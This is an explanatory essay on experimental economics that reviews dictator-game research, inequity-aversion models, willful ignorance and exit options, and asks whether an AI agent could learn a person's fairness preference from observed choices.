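# Moral Wiggle Room and Audience Effects: Is Human Fairness a Stable Preference That an AI Agent Can Learn?

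## What does it mean to say that people have a stable preference for fairness?

Many people will give up some of their own money so that a stranger gets more. Economists call this willingness a social preference, and since the 1980s they have studied it largely in the laboratory, using simple games played for cash. The results have two competing interpretations. One is that people have a preference for fair outcomes that holds across situations. The other is that much of their sharing depends on the setting. People share when a selfish choice would be obvious, and share less when they have moral wiggle room, which is a way to act selfishly without clearly appearing selfish to others or to themselves. A related term, audience effect, means a change in behavior caused by what others can observe or infer about a choice. Which interpretation is right matters to anyone who wants to predict people's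 behavior from their past choices, which now includes designers of AI agents that learn about human partners by watching them.

### The dictator game

In a dictator game, one person (the dictator) decides how to split a sum of money with another (the recipient), who cannot respond. The experimenter typically gives the dictator about $10, and the two play once without learning each other's names.

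The first dictator game in economics involved no real money. List (2007) recounts in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students in 1986 to imagine either splitting $20 evenly with another student or keeping $18 of it. Three-quarters chose the even split. Forsythe and colleagues later ran the game with real money and a finer range of possible gifts, and found that dictators gave away about 20 percent of the money they started with on average. Many experiments since then have had similar results. List cites a survey by Camerer, which found that typically more than 60 percent of dictators give something and the mean gift is about 20 percent.

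That mean doesn't show how widely gifts vary. In their review *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) point out that gifts cluster at zero and at half. In the data of Forsythe and colleagues, roughly a fifth of dictators gave nothing, another fifth gave half, and the rest gave amounts in between. Almost nobody in these games gives more than half.

Some givers probably misunderstand the game, but Capraro and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators who had all correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most money and still gave away 30.8 percent on average. The exact figure also depends on how the experimenter runs the game. Grech and colleagues distinguish three protocols that are all called the "dictator game". In the first, half of the subjects are dictators. In the second, everyone gives and receives at once. In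 the third, everyone decides but only half of the decisions count. Their reanalysis of past experiments suggests that giving differs between these protocols, so "20 percent" is better treated as a rough estimate than as a constant.

### Why economists read giving as a taste for fairness

The dictator game is useful because it removes some selfish reasons for sharing. In the older ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing, so a purely selfish person might offer 40 percent out of fear of rejection. In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the offer. If the game is also anonymous and played only once, the dictator has no future dealings with the recipient to protect. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, explain that researchers favor such games because they rule out future material benefits and reputation as motives.

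With those motives gone, the natural inference was that dictators give because they prefer the resulting distribution of money. List notes that this inference did not require abandoning rational choice theory, which does not specify what people want. The gifts contradict the extra assumption, which most economists had added out of habit, that people want only money for themselves. So theorists still assumed that people maximize something, but they included the other person's payoff in it. The resulting models describe outcome-based preferences, which depend only on who ends up with how much, not on how that outcome came about or who knows about it.

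The recipient in a standard dictator game cannot punish the dictator, but usually knows how much the dictator could have given. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) argue in *What you don't know won't hurt me* that some dictators may give because they don't want to look selfish, even to an anonymous stranger. A standard dictator game cannot distinguish these dictators from those who like equal outcomes, since both give $5.

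### The Fehr–Schmidt model

The best-known outcome-based model dates from 1999, when the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for inequity aversion, a preference in which unequal payoffs lower a person's utility. (Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the person wants them.) For two people, with x as one's own payoff and y as the other person's, it reads:

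U(x, y) = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here α (alpha) is the utility a person loses for each dollar they are behind the other person, and β (beta) is the utility they lose for each dollar they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 but less than 1. They find a β of 1 implausible because someone with that value would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. They acknowledge that some people enjoy being ahead and so have a negative β, but they leave these people out of the model because they barely affect the results of the games studied.

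Now take a dictator with $10 who gives away g dollars, up to half. She keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g, so her utility is

10 − g − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each dollar she passes costs her a dollar but closes the gap by two, since she goes down by one and the recipient goes up by one. Passing it is worth the cost exactly when 2β is greater than 1. Some values, with α set to 1:

| Gift | Final payoffs | Utility if β = 0.25 | Utility if β = 0.5 | Utility if β = 0.6 |
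|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 and $0 | 7.5 | 5 | 4 |
| $2 | $8 and $2 | 6.5 | 5 | 4.4 |
| $5 | $5 and $5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $6 | $4 and $6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The dictator with a β of 0.25 keeps everything, and the one with a β of 0.6 splits equally. A dictator with a β of exactly 0.5 is indifferent among all gifts from nothing to $5. No dictator gives more than half, because each dollar past that point leaves her with less money and further behind the recipient.

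So the formula predicts an equal split or no gift, but many real dictators give $1, $2 or $3. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute this prediction, and they fix the formula by letting the pain of being ahead grow faster than the lead. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 times the square of the lead. Keeping all $10 then yields a utility of 5, an equal split also yields 5, and giving $2.50 yields the maximum, 6.25. The revised formula can therefore predict gifts between nothing and half, but it no longer has the single threshold at one-half.

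A second problem is that the model can match the average gift but be wrong about how many people give. To match offers in ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have a β of 0, 30 percent have 0.25, and 40 percent have 0.6. With those shares, the model predicts that 40 percent of people in a dictator game give half and 60 percent give nothing. The average gift is then 20 percent, which matches the usual figure, but in experiments more than 60 percent of people give something.

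Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, later pooled 144 published estimates of β and found a mean of 0.331, with a 95 percent interval from 0.266 to 0.396. Fehr and Charness report a mean of 0.387 for dictator experiments alone. Both means are below one-half, so a dictator with either β would keep the whole $10 under the linear formula. Nunnari and Pozzi also found large differences between studies and between people within a study, so predicting what a particular person will do requires knowing that person's β.

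### Giving responds to its price

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether individuals have a utility function for giving at all, whether or not it follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Each of 176 economics students divided tokens with an anonymous partner eight or eleven times, and the value of a token changed from one decision to the next. In one decision a token was worth three points to the student who held it and one point to the partner who received it; in another the values were reversed. The price of giving, meaning what the dictator sacrifices for each point the recipient gains, ranged from a quarter of a point to four points. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid it out at ten cents a point.

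Students gave less when the price of giving was higher. Out of 75 tokens, they passed 22.7 on average when each point for the partner cost them half a point, and 15.5 when it cost them two points. Out of 40 tokens, they passed 14.8 on average at the lowest price and 3.4 at the highest.

Andreoni and Miller also checked each student's choices against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). In its simplest form, the axiom says that a person who picks A when B is affordable should not, on another occasion, pick B when they could have A with money left over. The full axiom extends this rule to longer chains of choices. A well-behaved utility function could have produced someone's choices if and only if they obey the axiom. Only 18 of the 176 students broke this or a related axiom, and just three did so by more than a small margin. The test was also hard to pass by luck, since 78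 percent of simulated students who chose at random failed it with eight decisions and 95 percent failed with eleven.

*Giving According to GARP* is strong evidence that altruism can be as orderly as a taste for any other good. That evidence is perhaps slightly weaker than it first looked, because *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* reports more violations of GARP than earlier work had found, and attributes them to dictators who respond too little to the price of giving.

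People can also have an orderly preference for something other than equality. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 40 students were perfectly selfish, 25 always equalized the two payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whichever person could get more out of them. When a token was worth one point to keep and three to pass, a student in this last group would pass all 40 tokens, leaving the partner with 120 points and themselves with none. No α and β that satisfy Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions can produce that choice, because the student gives up 40 points to end up 120 behind. "Fairness" here covers at least two preferences, one for equal payoffs and one for the largest total, and a single β measures only the first.

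### What an AI agent would do with β

An AI agent that works with a person needs a partner model, an internal model of what that person wants and will do. A social preference is an attractive part of such a model because the agent can infer β from a few of its partner's choices, then use the formula to predict her choices in settings where it has never seen her act. Suppose the partner splits $10 equally. On the linear formula, her β must be at least 0.5. She would prefer $5 each to $10 for herself and $2 for someone else only if 5 is greater than 10 − 8β, that is, if β exceeds 0.625, so one equal split isn't enough to predict this choice. A few more choices with different trade-offs between her payoff and the other person's would narrow β down, and the agent could then compute a prediction for any pair of payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt suggested testing their theory on human subjects in the same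 way, by estimating each person's parameters in one game and checking whether the person's behavior in other games fits. But the formula takes only the two payoffs, so the agent's prediction will be the same whether the partner acts in public or in secret.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Whether such predictions hold up depends on what stays the same when the setting changes, and the word "stable" blurs three possibilities.

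A preference is stable over time if a person who plays the same game weeks or months later makes about the same choice. It is stable across payoffs if one set of parameters fits a person's choices in games with different stakes, prices of giving or moves. The experiments in *Selfish in the End?* address both kinds of stability. Subjects played several dictator games and prisoner's dilemmas (games in which each of two players earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does), and repeat runs then tested whether their behavior lasted.

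A preference for fairness can be stable across payoffs and still lead to different behavior in different games. Fehr and Charness give the example of people who dislike inequality so much that they would reject any ultimatum offer below 40 percent. When two of them compete for an offer of 3 percent, and the proposer needs only one acceptance, each will accept if she expects the other to, because rejecting would no longer prevent the unequal result. Fehr and Schmidt's theory was attractive when it appeared mainly because it explained both the refusals and this apparent indifference to fairness with the same preference.

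Stability across circumstances is a separate requirement. To test it, the experimenter keeps the payoffs from each choice the same and changes what the dictator knows, which other options she has, or who can find out what she did. If her preference depends only on outcomes, none of these changes should affect it. If she prefers $5 each to $10 for herself and nothing for the recipient, she should still prefer it when no one can find out what she chose. She may choose a new option when one is added, but if she rejects it, it should not change how she ranks the old ones.

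This prediction is unusually easy to test because the test doesn't require estimating β. If the experimenter randomly assigns people to two versions of a game with the same payoffs, both groups should contain about the same mix of selfish and generous people, so they should give about the same amounts. A clear difference in giving counts against every outcome-based model.

A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who gives half whenever the recipient will hear about it, and nothing otherwise, may behave this way consistently for years. But an agent that had only seen her give in the open would assign her a high β and mispredict her the first time she acted unobserved. Andreoni and Miller left this possibility to future work. They wrote that anonymity and the framing of a decision were already known to affect results, and proposed that preferences might be orderly within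 any one setting but shift systematically between settings. When they checked their estimates against other dictator experiments, they left out two prominent ones with stricter anonymity procedures, in which average giving was only 9.2 and 15 percent.

Most of the experiments in the dispute over dictator giving test whether a preference for fairness is stable across circumstances. Some let dictators decline free information about how their choice affects the recipient, leave quietly before the recipient hears of the game, or take money as well as give it. Others change who can trace a choice back to the dictator.

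## Do people stay fair when they can avoid knowing whom they hurt?

A dictator who prefers equal outcomes should want to know which option produces them. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* with a game that gave each dictator two options. Option A paid her $6 and the recipient $1. Option B paid them $5 each, so choosing B cost her $1 and gave the recipient $4 more. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 74 percent chose B, according to Spiekermann's (2013) *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*.

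In the hidden-information treatment, A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid her $5, but she did not know what the recipient would get. One of two payoff tables applied, each with a probability of one-half:

| Option | If interests conflict | If interests align |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient | $6 for the dictator, $5 for the recipient |
| B | $5 for the dictator, $5 for the recipient | $5 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient |

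The dictator could press a button to see which table applied, at no charge, or choose between A and B without looking. Forty-four percent of the dictators chose without looking. Declining free information about how one's choice affects others is called willful ignorance. Among dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, 63 percent took the $6, compared with 26 percent in the version with visible payoffs.

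The whole increase came from people who did not look. Larson and Capra's replication, *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), reprints the original breakdown for the conflicting table. Every dictator who stayed ignorant chose A, while only 25 percent of those who pressed the button did, about the same as in the baseline.

The percentages come from small groups, with 5 of 19 dictators choosing selfishly in the baseline and 10 of 16 in the hidden-information treatment. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this low, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time. With one fewer selfish dictator in the hidden-information treatment, the result would have missed the standard 5 percent cutoff, so later replications matter more than usual.

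### What a fixed preference predicts

The Fehr–Schmidt formula gives an exact prediction for this experiment. Only β matters, because the dictator is not behind the recipient in any of the four outcomes. When interests conflict, A is worth 6 − 5β to her and B is worth 5, so she prefers the fair option, B, if her β is above 0.2. This threshold is lower than the 0.5 in the ordinary $10 game because giving up a dollar narrows the gap by $5 here instead of $2. When interests align, A is worth 6 − β and B is worth 5 − 4β, so anyone who does not enjoy being ahead chooses A.

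Suppose her β is above 0.2. If she presses the button, she will choose B under the conflicting table and A under the aligned one, so her expected utility is

½ · 5 + ½ · (6 − β) = 5.5 − 0.5β

If she stays ignorant and takes the $6, it is

½ · (6 − 5β) + ½ · (6 − β) = 6 − 3β

She could also stay ignorant and choose B, but her utility would then be 5 − 2β, which is lower than from choosing A for every β below 1. Pressing the button therefore raises her utility by 2.5β − 0.5, which is positive exactly when β is above 0.2, so the people who should want the information are the same ones who would be fair if they had it.

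| β | Choice if interests visibly conflict | Utility if she reveals | Utility if she stays ignorant and takes $6 | Value of the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 0.25 | B | 5.375 | 5.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | B | 5.25 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | B | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1 |

The last column is in dollars. A person with a β of 0.5 should be willing to pay up to 75 cents to look, but looking was free in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment.

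Under the Fehr–Schmidt model, only people with a β below 0.2 have no use for the information, and 26 percent of dictators in the baseline chose as such people would. At least 74 percent of dictators should therefore have pressed the button, but only 56 percent did. The argument doesn't depend on the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Spiekermann points out that a dictator with any preference over distributions of money would reveal the payoffs to satisfy it. The prediction also stays the same if dictators judge fairness by each person's average payoff. Staying ignorant and taking the $6 gives the recipient an average of $3, revealing gives an average of $5, and neither utility changes.

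A fixed β could still explain this result. For someone whose β is 0.25, pressing the button is worth only 12.5 cents, so a small dislike of clicking or waiting, or a moment's inattention, could be enough to stop her. Fehr and Schmidt put 30 percent of people at that value and another 30 percent at zero. If both groups stayed ignorant, 60 percent of dictators would take the $6, very close to the 63 percent who did. Twelve cents is a lot to pay to avoid one click, but inattention requires no dislike of clicking, and it turns out to be a serious rival to the original interpretation.

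Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded instead that many people are fair in the baseline mainly because they "intrinsically dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or others". Someone who doesn't know what the recipient will get can take the $6 and still tell herself that she might have done no harm.

Spiekermann describes another possibility, which he and Weiss had proposed in separate work. Some people may believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. These people aren't pretending to be fair in the baseline, but an outcome-based model still can't fully capture their rule, because the rule depends on what the dictator knows as well as on who gets how much.

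### Two other ways to avoid looking selfish

Dana, Weber and Kuang also ran two treatments in which dictators knew all of the payoffs. In the plausible-deniability treatment, a computer could cut the dictator off before she chose and pick A or B with equal probability. The recipient saw only the payment and could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen it. *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2016) reused the original timing, in which the cutoff came after an average of 4 seconds (standard deviation 0.3 seconds).

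Of the dictators who chose in time, 55 percent took the $6. Several others let the time run out, although they seem to have had enough time to choose. Waiting makes no sense for someone who cares only about outcomes. At a β of 0.5, the fair option, B, is worth 5 and the selfish option, A, is worth 3.5, so letting the computer choose is worth only 4.25 on average. Regner suggests that people who worry about the recipient's opinion can choose A and let the recipient blame the computer, while people who worry about their opinion of themselves can wait and get the selfish outcome half of the time without choosing it. However, the baseline had no time limit, so some of the increase in selfish choices might come from haste.

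In the multiple-dictator treatment, two dictators shared one recipient. If both chose A, each dictator got $6 and the recipient got $1. If either chose B, all three got $5. In this treatment, 65 percent of dictators chose A. According to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, people reveal their true preferences only in a setup like this, where nobody can single out one person to condemn.

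Adding a second dictator changes the outcomes as well as the blame, so that conclusion is too quick. For groups of more than two, Fehr and Schmidt average a person's gaps with everyone else. If both dictators choose A, each is $5 ahead of the recipient but level with the other dictator, so the average lead is $2.50. The outcome is then worth 6 − 2.5β to each dictator, while the fair outcome is still worth 5. A dictator now prefers the fair outcome only if her β is above 0.4, up from 0.2 with one dictator. With the 30–30–40 split of β values that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, the share of selfish choices should rise from 30 percent with one dictator to 60 percent with two. The observed share rose from 26 to 65 percent.

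So a fixed β can explain the multiple-dictator result about as well as moral wiggle room can. Each dictator also has less at stake in this version, since one who expects the other to choose B will get the same $5 whatever she does. The hidden-information treatment is a much cleaner test because it has the same two people and possible payoffs as the baseline, and only the dictator's knowledge differs.

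### Replications

Larson and Capra suspected that the button itself discouraged dictators from learning the recipient's payoffs. Pressing it took a little effort and delayed the dictator's payment. People also tend to judge harm through inaction less harshly than harm through action, and a dictator in the original experiment stayed ignorant by doing nothing. They therefore replaced the button with two paper folders, one labeled as revealing the recipient's payoffs and the other as not revealing them. Each dictator had to open one folder, so both choices took the same effort and time.

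The experiment was also double-blind, so not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. Each dictator took an envelope in private, kept her own share, and dropped the recipient's share into a box. Selfish choices rose from 22 percent with visible payoffs to 78 percent with hidden ones, and 53 percent of dictators opened the folder that kept them ignorant. If dictators were protecting an image, for many it was probably their self-image, since nobody else could connect them with their choice.

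Larson and Capra recruited only 54 students, half of whom were recipients. Their percentages correspond to two selfish dictators out of nine and seven out of nine. The p-value they report, 0.028, matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction; a two-sided test gives 0.057. Ignorance also can't explain all the selfish choices, because 60 percent of the dictators who opened the revealing folder and found that interests conflicted (apparently three out of five) took the $6 anyway. Larson and Capra speculate that even an informed dictator had some deniability, because the recipient could not be sure that the dictator had looked.

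Larger studies have since found the same pattern. *Understanding moral wiggle room* (tho Pesch, 2023) reports a pilot with about 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, in which the recipients were charities. When the payoffs were visible, 69.4 percent of participants chose the generous option, compared with 34.4 percent when they could stay ignorant. In the latter case, 56.5 percent never looked. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40 percent avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when the experimenter told them. That is less than half the 37-point difference that Dana, Weber and Kuang found, but striking results from small samples often shrink when repeated at scale.

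The share of people who stay ignorant varies widely between studies. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reexamined 14 of the studies in that meta-analysis, all of which used a version of the hidden-payoff game. Across these studies, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 percent) stayed ignorant, almost exactly the original figure, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 percent. Other experiments, including one in 20 countries, have found the behavior outside Western student samples.

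Some of the variation makes economic sense. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when it is cheaper to get or when fairness costs them less. Other influences, such as the default option, are harder to explain. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, changed only what happened if a dictator did nothing. 45 percent of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed, 25 percent when they had to click for either choice, and 3 percent when they had to click to stay ignorant.

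If about a quarter of people would be selfish even with full information, the middle figure of 25 percent ignorance is compatible with a fixed preference, because pressing the button would not change those people's choice. Larson and Capra's 53 percent also came from an active choice and exceeds the ceiling derived above, but it is based on no more than 18 dictators.

The experiment can't show whether defaults matter because most ignorance is laziness or because they change how well ignorance works as an excuse. Both explanations predict that ignorance will fall from the first version to the third. Under the second explanation, it falls because a dictator who never pressed a button can tell herself that she didn't think about it, while one who clicked to keep the payoffs hidden has to admit that she wanted them hidden.

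Screen layout can affect how many people choose ignorance. In a 2025 experiment, Grossman and colleagues found much less ignorance when people chose whether to look and then, on a second screen, how to divide the money than when they made both choices on one screen. Yet in Grossman's earlier work, ignorance rates were nearly identical with the two layouts. Grossman and Hua add that small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects in pilot studies, and that asking people what they believed about others' behavior sharply reduced ignorance in one experiment.

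Some studies found no effect, including some with Norwegian samples and some in donation settings. Evidence is mixed from games in which someone has first done the decision-maker a favor. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2014) found that an excuse made no difference there, while Regner found that it did. The size of the effect depends on details that most people would consider irrelevant to fairness, which is almost as much of a problem for predicting behavior as the basic effect. Replacing "β" with "β, unless there is a chance to stay ignorant" would therefore not be enough.

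### Is ignorance really an excuse?

The main evidence so far that people use ignorance as an excuse is that those who stay ignorant make selfish choices. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who stay ignorant for innocent reasons, such as boredom, would choose the same way. A dictator who has declined to look knows that A pays her a dollar more, but has no idea which option is better for the recipient. As the calculation above showed, even a strongly inequity-averse person would then take the $6.

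Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, added a control group that made the same kind of decision with the same kind of hidden information, but divided money between other people. These participants could not use ignorance as an excuse to enrich themselves, so any ignorance in this group must have had another cause. Many of them avoided the information too, so Exley and Kessler concluded that concern for one's image contributes to ignorance, but substantially less than one might have expected.

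People with none of their own money at stake serve as a baseline, like the placebo group in a drug trial. If, hypothetically, 40 percent of people avoided information when their own money was at stake and 30 percent did when it wasn't, image concerns would explain only the extra 10 points, or a quarter of the ignorance. Because the two groups contain different people, the comparison can't identify which individuals were looking for an excuse.

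The most detailed attempt to do that is by tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*. They followed the same Mechanical Turk participants through four rounds of decisions over ten days. Each person faced three kinds of decision, once with all payoffs visible and once with some hidden behind a button.

In the Self–Other context, participants divided money between themselves and a charity, as in the original experiment. In the Other–Other context, they divided it between two charities and had to choose between an efficient option and a fair one. In the No-Tradeoff context, their choice affected how much only one of the two charities got, so anyone who looked at the payoffs would see that one option was better.

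Three motives could lead people to stay ignorant in the Self–Other context. They might want an excuse to keep more money. They might dislike having to weigh one good against another, which the study calls tradeoff aversion. Or they might not be paying attention. Only the last two make sense in the Other–Other context, and only inattention makes sense in the No-Tradeoff context. The results were:

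| Context | Stayed ignorant | Shift in choices when ignorance was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Self–Other | 22.5% | 12.1 points toward the selfish option |
| Other–Other | 20.4% | 12.5 points toward the efficient option |
| No-Tradeoff | 13.5% | 5.7 points toward the worse option |

People avoided information almost as often when they had nothing to gain from doing so as when they did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their choices also shifted by about the same amount. Under Exley and Kessler's method, only about 9 percent of the ignorance in the Self–Other context (the extra 2.1 points out of 22.5) would come from a desire for an excuse.

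That estimate is probably too low. In the repeated decisions, 16 percent of the people who ever stayed ignorant did so only in the Other–Other context, and these people were unusually prosocial. The researchers suggest that this group may have wanted to leave a hard choice between efficiency and fairness to chance. That motive is missing when one's own money is at stake, so it inflates the control rate and makes excuses look rarer than they are.

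Following individuals across both versions avoids this difficulty. In the Self–Other context, 61 percent of participants chose the prosocial option in both versions and 19 percent chose the selfish option in both. Another 17 percent were prosocial when they could see all the payoffs and selfish when they could avoid seeing them. The remaining 3 percent did the reverse, which gives a rough idea of how many people switch for no particular reason. An observer who predicted that each person would repeat the choice they made with visible payoffs would have been right about four times out of five. Most of the wrong predictions would have overestimated generosity.

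Even among the 17 percent, the excuse account doesn't fit everyone. About a quarter of them had pressed the button, so they knew what their selfish choice would cost the charity. To find the clear cases of excuse-seeking, tho Pesch and colleagues checked whether people who stayed ignorant in the Self–Other context had also done so in the other two contexts. About 41 percent of these decisions to stay ignorant came from people who avoided information only when their own money was at stake. Another 33 percent came from people who avoided it in all three contexts, which suggests inattention, and 19 percent came from people who avoided it in the two contexts with a tradeoff.

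Of the first group, 52 percent had been generous with visible payoffs and selfish with hidden ones. Most of the others were selfish both times, so they had no obvious need for an excuse, although some may have stayed ignorant to avoid feeling bad. Multiplying 41 percent by 52 percent gives the headline estimate that about 21 percent of ignorance decisions clearly fit the excuse account. Since only 22.5 percent of participants stayed ignorant in that context, the clear cases are roughly 5 percent of all participants.

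This estimate is less reliable than the size of the study suggests. Of the 1,110 people who started, 878 remained in the final sample, but the test statistics and percentages for the 61–19–17 split imply only about 448 people. The 17 percent who switched are then about 76 people. The classification by where people stayed ignorant appears to cover about 720 people, of whom 71 avoided information only in the Self–Other context. So there are at most 37 clear cases of excuse-seeking. Participants who failed the comprehension questions in a later round made no decision in that round, which would explain some of the missing data, and these participants are unlikely to be a random selection. Those who left the study altogether were less prosocial and less conscientious than those who stayed.

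The order of the decisions creates another problem. The researchers varied when participants faced the Self–Other and Other–Other decisions, but everyone faced the No-Tradeoff decision with hidden payoffs in the last round, according to the procedure described in tho Pesch's dissertation. People also became less likely to stay ignorant as the study went on. Some participants who ignored everything early on out of inattention may have learned to press the button by the final round. The study would then have misclassified them as tradeoff-averse or excuse-seeking, which would make the 21 percent figure too high.

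But the study can also undercount excuses, because it assigns each person only one motive. Someone who avoids information in all three contexts is classed as inattentive, though she may be inattentive when dividing money between charities and glad of an excuse when her own money is involved. The 21 percent is best read as the share of ignorance that is hard to explain in any other way. The share in which an excuse played some part could be considerably larger.

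Participants also completed a Social Value Orientation (SVO) test, which measures how much weight a person gives to another's payoff relative to her own. People who were generous only when payoffs were visible scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish on both SVO and proneness to guilt. This gives some support to the excuse account, since an excuse is most useful to someone who cares enough to feel guilty but not enough to give up the money happily.

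A fixed β with some inattention predicts it too. People whose β is only a little above 0.2 would be fair if informed, but they gain so little from pressing the button that they could easily fail to do so. The three groups also did not differ in their fear of negative evaluation, which counts against the idea that they were worried about what others would think.

Vu and colleagues concluded more confidently that the evidence fits people seeking excuses to keep a positive image of themselves. They point out that ignorant people choose selfishly, but tho Pesch and colleagues object that ignorant people would do so whatever their motive. A more informative finding is that people who chose to learn the consequences were about 7 percentage points more generous than people whom the experimenter informed without asking. If ignorance were pure inattention, unrelated to how much people care about others,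 the two groups should have been equally generous. So the people who stay ignorant are, on average, less generous to begin with.

Some of the people who stay ignorant may not be avoiding an obligation, because people who are selfish in every circumstance also have little reason to look. The meta-analysis allows a rough estimate of how many aren't always selfish. If 40 percent of people stay ignorant, and altruistic choices fall by 15.6 percentage points as a result, then about 39 percent of those who stay ignorant would have chosen altruistically if told the consequences. This assumes that ignorant people almost never pick the altruistic option and that choosing to look doesn't change what people do next. The other 61 percent would have been selfish anyway. An outcome-based model can explain their behavior, so the dispute is about the 39 percent.

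The best evidence against a purely innocent explanation of the smaller group comes from experiments that change how people can use the information. Grossman and Hua report that people readily press the button when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice, even if ignorance is the default. Inattentive people would miss the button whether or not ignorance gave them an excuse. Other experiments have found that observers also treat ignorance as an excuse, punishing a selfish choice less when the person who made it had not looked.

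An inattentive dictator may have a stable β. She would act on it if someone showed her the recipient's payoffs, and a model that tracked what she had noticed could predict her choices. Giving an excuse-seeker the same information changes what she wants to do, because it takes away an excuse she valued, and she may well look for another.

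## Will people pay to leave a situation in which they would have shared?

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana and colleagues added an exit option that let dictators leave the dictator game without the recipient ever learning about the game. A dictator who never presses a button may not have noticed it, but inattention explains much less when she has to accept an offer, give up a dollar and cancel a gift she has just decided to make.

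Their first study took place at Carnegie Mellon University, where 80 students had come to fill out surveys for $10. Afterward, the experimenters silently handed half of them instructions for an unannounced dictator game. Each dictator divided another $10, in whole dollars, with an anonymous person in the same room. She knew that this person would later read both players' instructions, even if she gave nothing. She received a second sheet only after writing down her division, and it offered her $9 instead. If she accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never hear about the game, and she would not leave the room any sooner.

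The planned gifts were ordinary, averaging $2.40. Then 11 of the 40 dictators took the $9 and left, including nine who had planned to give something. When the researchers repeated the game several months later, 9 of 21 dictators left. Across both studies, 20 of 61 left, including 17 of the 43 who had planned to give. The size of the planned gift had little to do with who left.

### Why no outcome-based preference fits

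A dictator who leaves gets $9, and the recipient gets nothing. If she had played the game, she could have kept all $10, or kept the same $9 and given the recipient $1. So a selfish dictator should stay and keep everything, and one who cares about the recipient should stay and give at least $1.

This argument holds for every β below 1, because under the Fehr–Schmidt formula leaving is worth 9(1 − β) and keeping everything is worth 10(1 − β). The loss from leaving is also too big to blame on inattention. A dictator with a β of 0.25 lost only 12.5 cents by not looking in the hidden-information game, but she loses 75 cents by leaving. A dictator with a β of 0.6, who would have split the money equally, loses $1.40 by leaving.

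A dictator who wrote down an equal split and then left with the $9 made two inconsistent choices. She first chose $5 each over $10 for herself and nothing for the recipient. The second sheet then let her choose only between that split and the $9, and she took the $9, leaving the recipient nothing. Together, these choices imply that she prefers $9 to $10 when the recipient gets nothing either way. Such inconsistency was rare among Andreoni and Miller's students, who made all their choices under the same conditions.

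A defender of outcome-based preferences could explain the 17 givers who left by saying that they may have regretted their generosity and seen a way to get most of the money back. But regret would not explain why three dictators who had planned to keep all $10 gave up a dollar to leave.

In a test from the second study that bears on this reply, another 24 dictators played a private version, in which the recipient would not hear about the game whatever the dictator did. Any gift would arrive with a note that thanked the recipient for their time and described the money as an additional payment. Since the recipients had just done other paid tasks, they accepted these payments without question. Thirteen of the 24 planned to give, and then all 24 got the same offer of $9.

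Only one of the 24 dictators in the private game left, and she had planned to give nothing. If people left because they regretted their planned gifts, the 13 givers in the private game should have been tempted too, since a dictator who had written down $5 could have left with $9. The groups are small, but by Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 9 of 21 and 1 of 24 only about three times in 1,000.

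Dana and colleagues used the same comparison against other explanations. Dictators might leave because it relieves them of responsibility for the recipient, because they prefer having no choice to make, or because they assume that an experimenter who offers an option wants people to take it. All of these motives should have applied in the private game too. The comparison isn't perfect. People who give only when the recipient will know about it had no reason to plan a gift in the private game, so the 13 who did plan one may have been unusually committed to giving. But this would still mean that some people's giving depends on what the recipient will know.

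### Adding expectations to the utility function

Dana and colleagues proposed that dictators dislike falling short of what they think the recipient expects, an idea that later theorists developed under the name of guilt aversion. Their formula, adapted from a model of tipping cab drivers, can be written for a $10 game as

U = 10 − g − s · |e − g|

Here g is the gift, e is the gift that the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and s is her sensitivity to the gap between the two. Suppose that e is $5. For gifts up to $5, the formula becomes

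U = (10 − 5s) + (s − 1)g

If s is below 1, each dollar she gives lowers her utility, so she keeps everything and her utility is 10 − 5s. If s is above 1, she gives $5 and her utility is 5. If she leaves, the recipient expects nothing and gets nothing, so the gap disappears and her utility is 9. Leaving is therefore better than keeping everything when 9 is greater than 10 − 5s, or when s is above 0.2.

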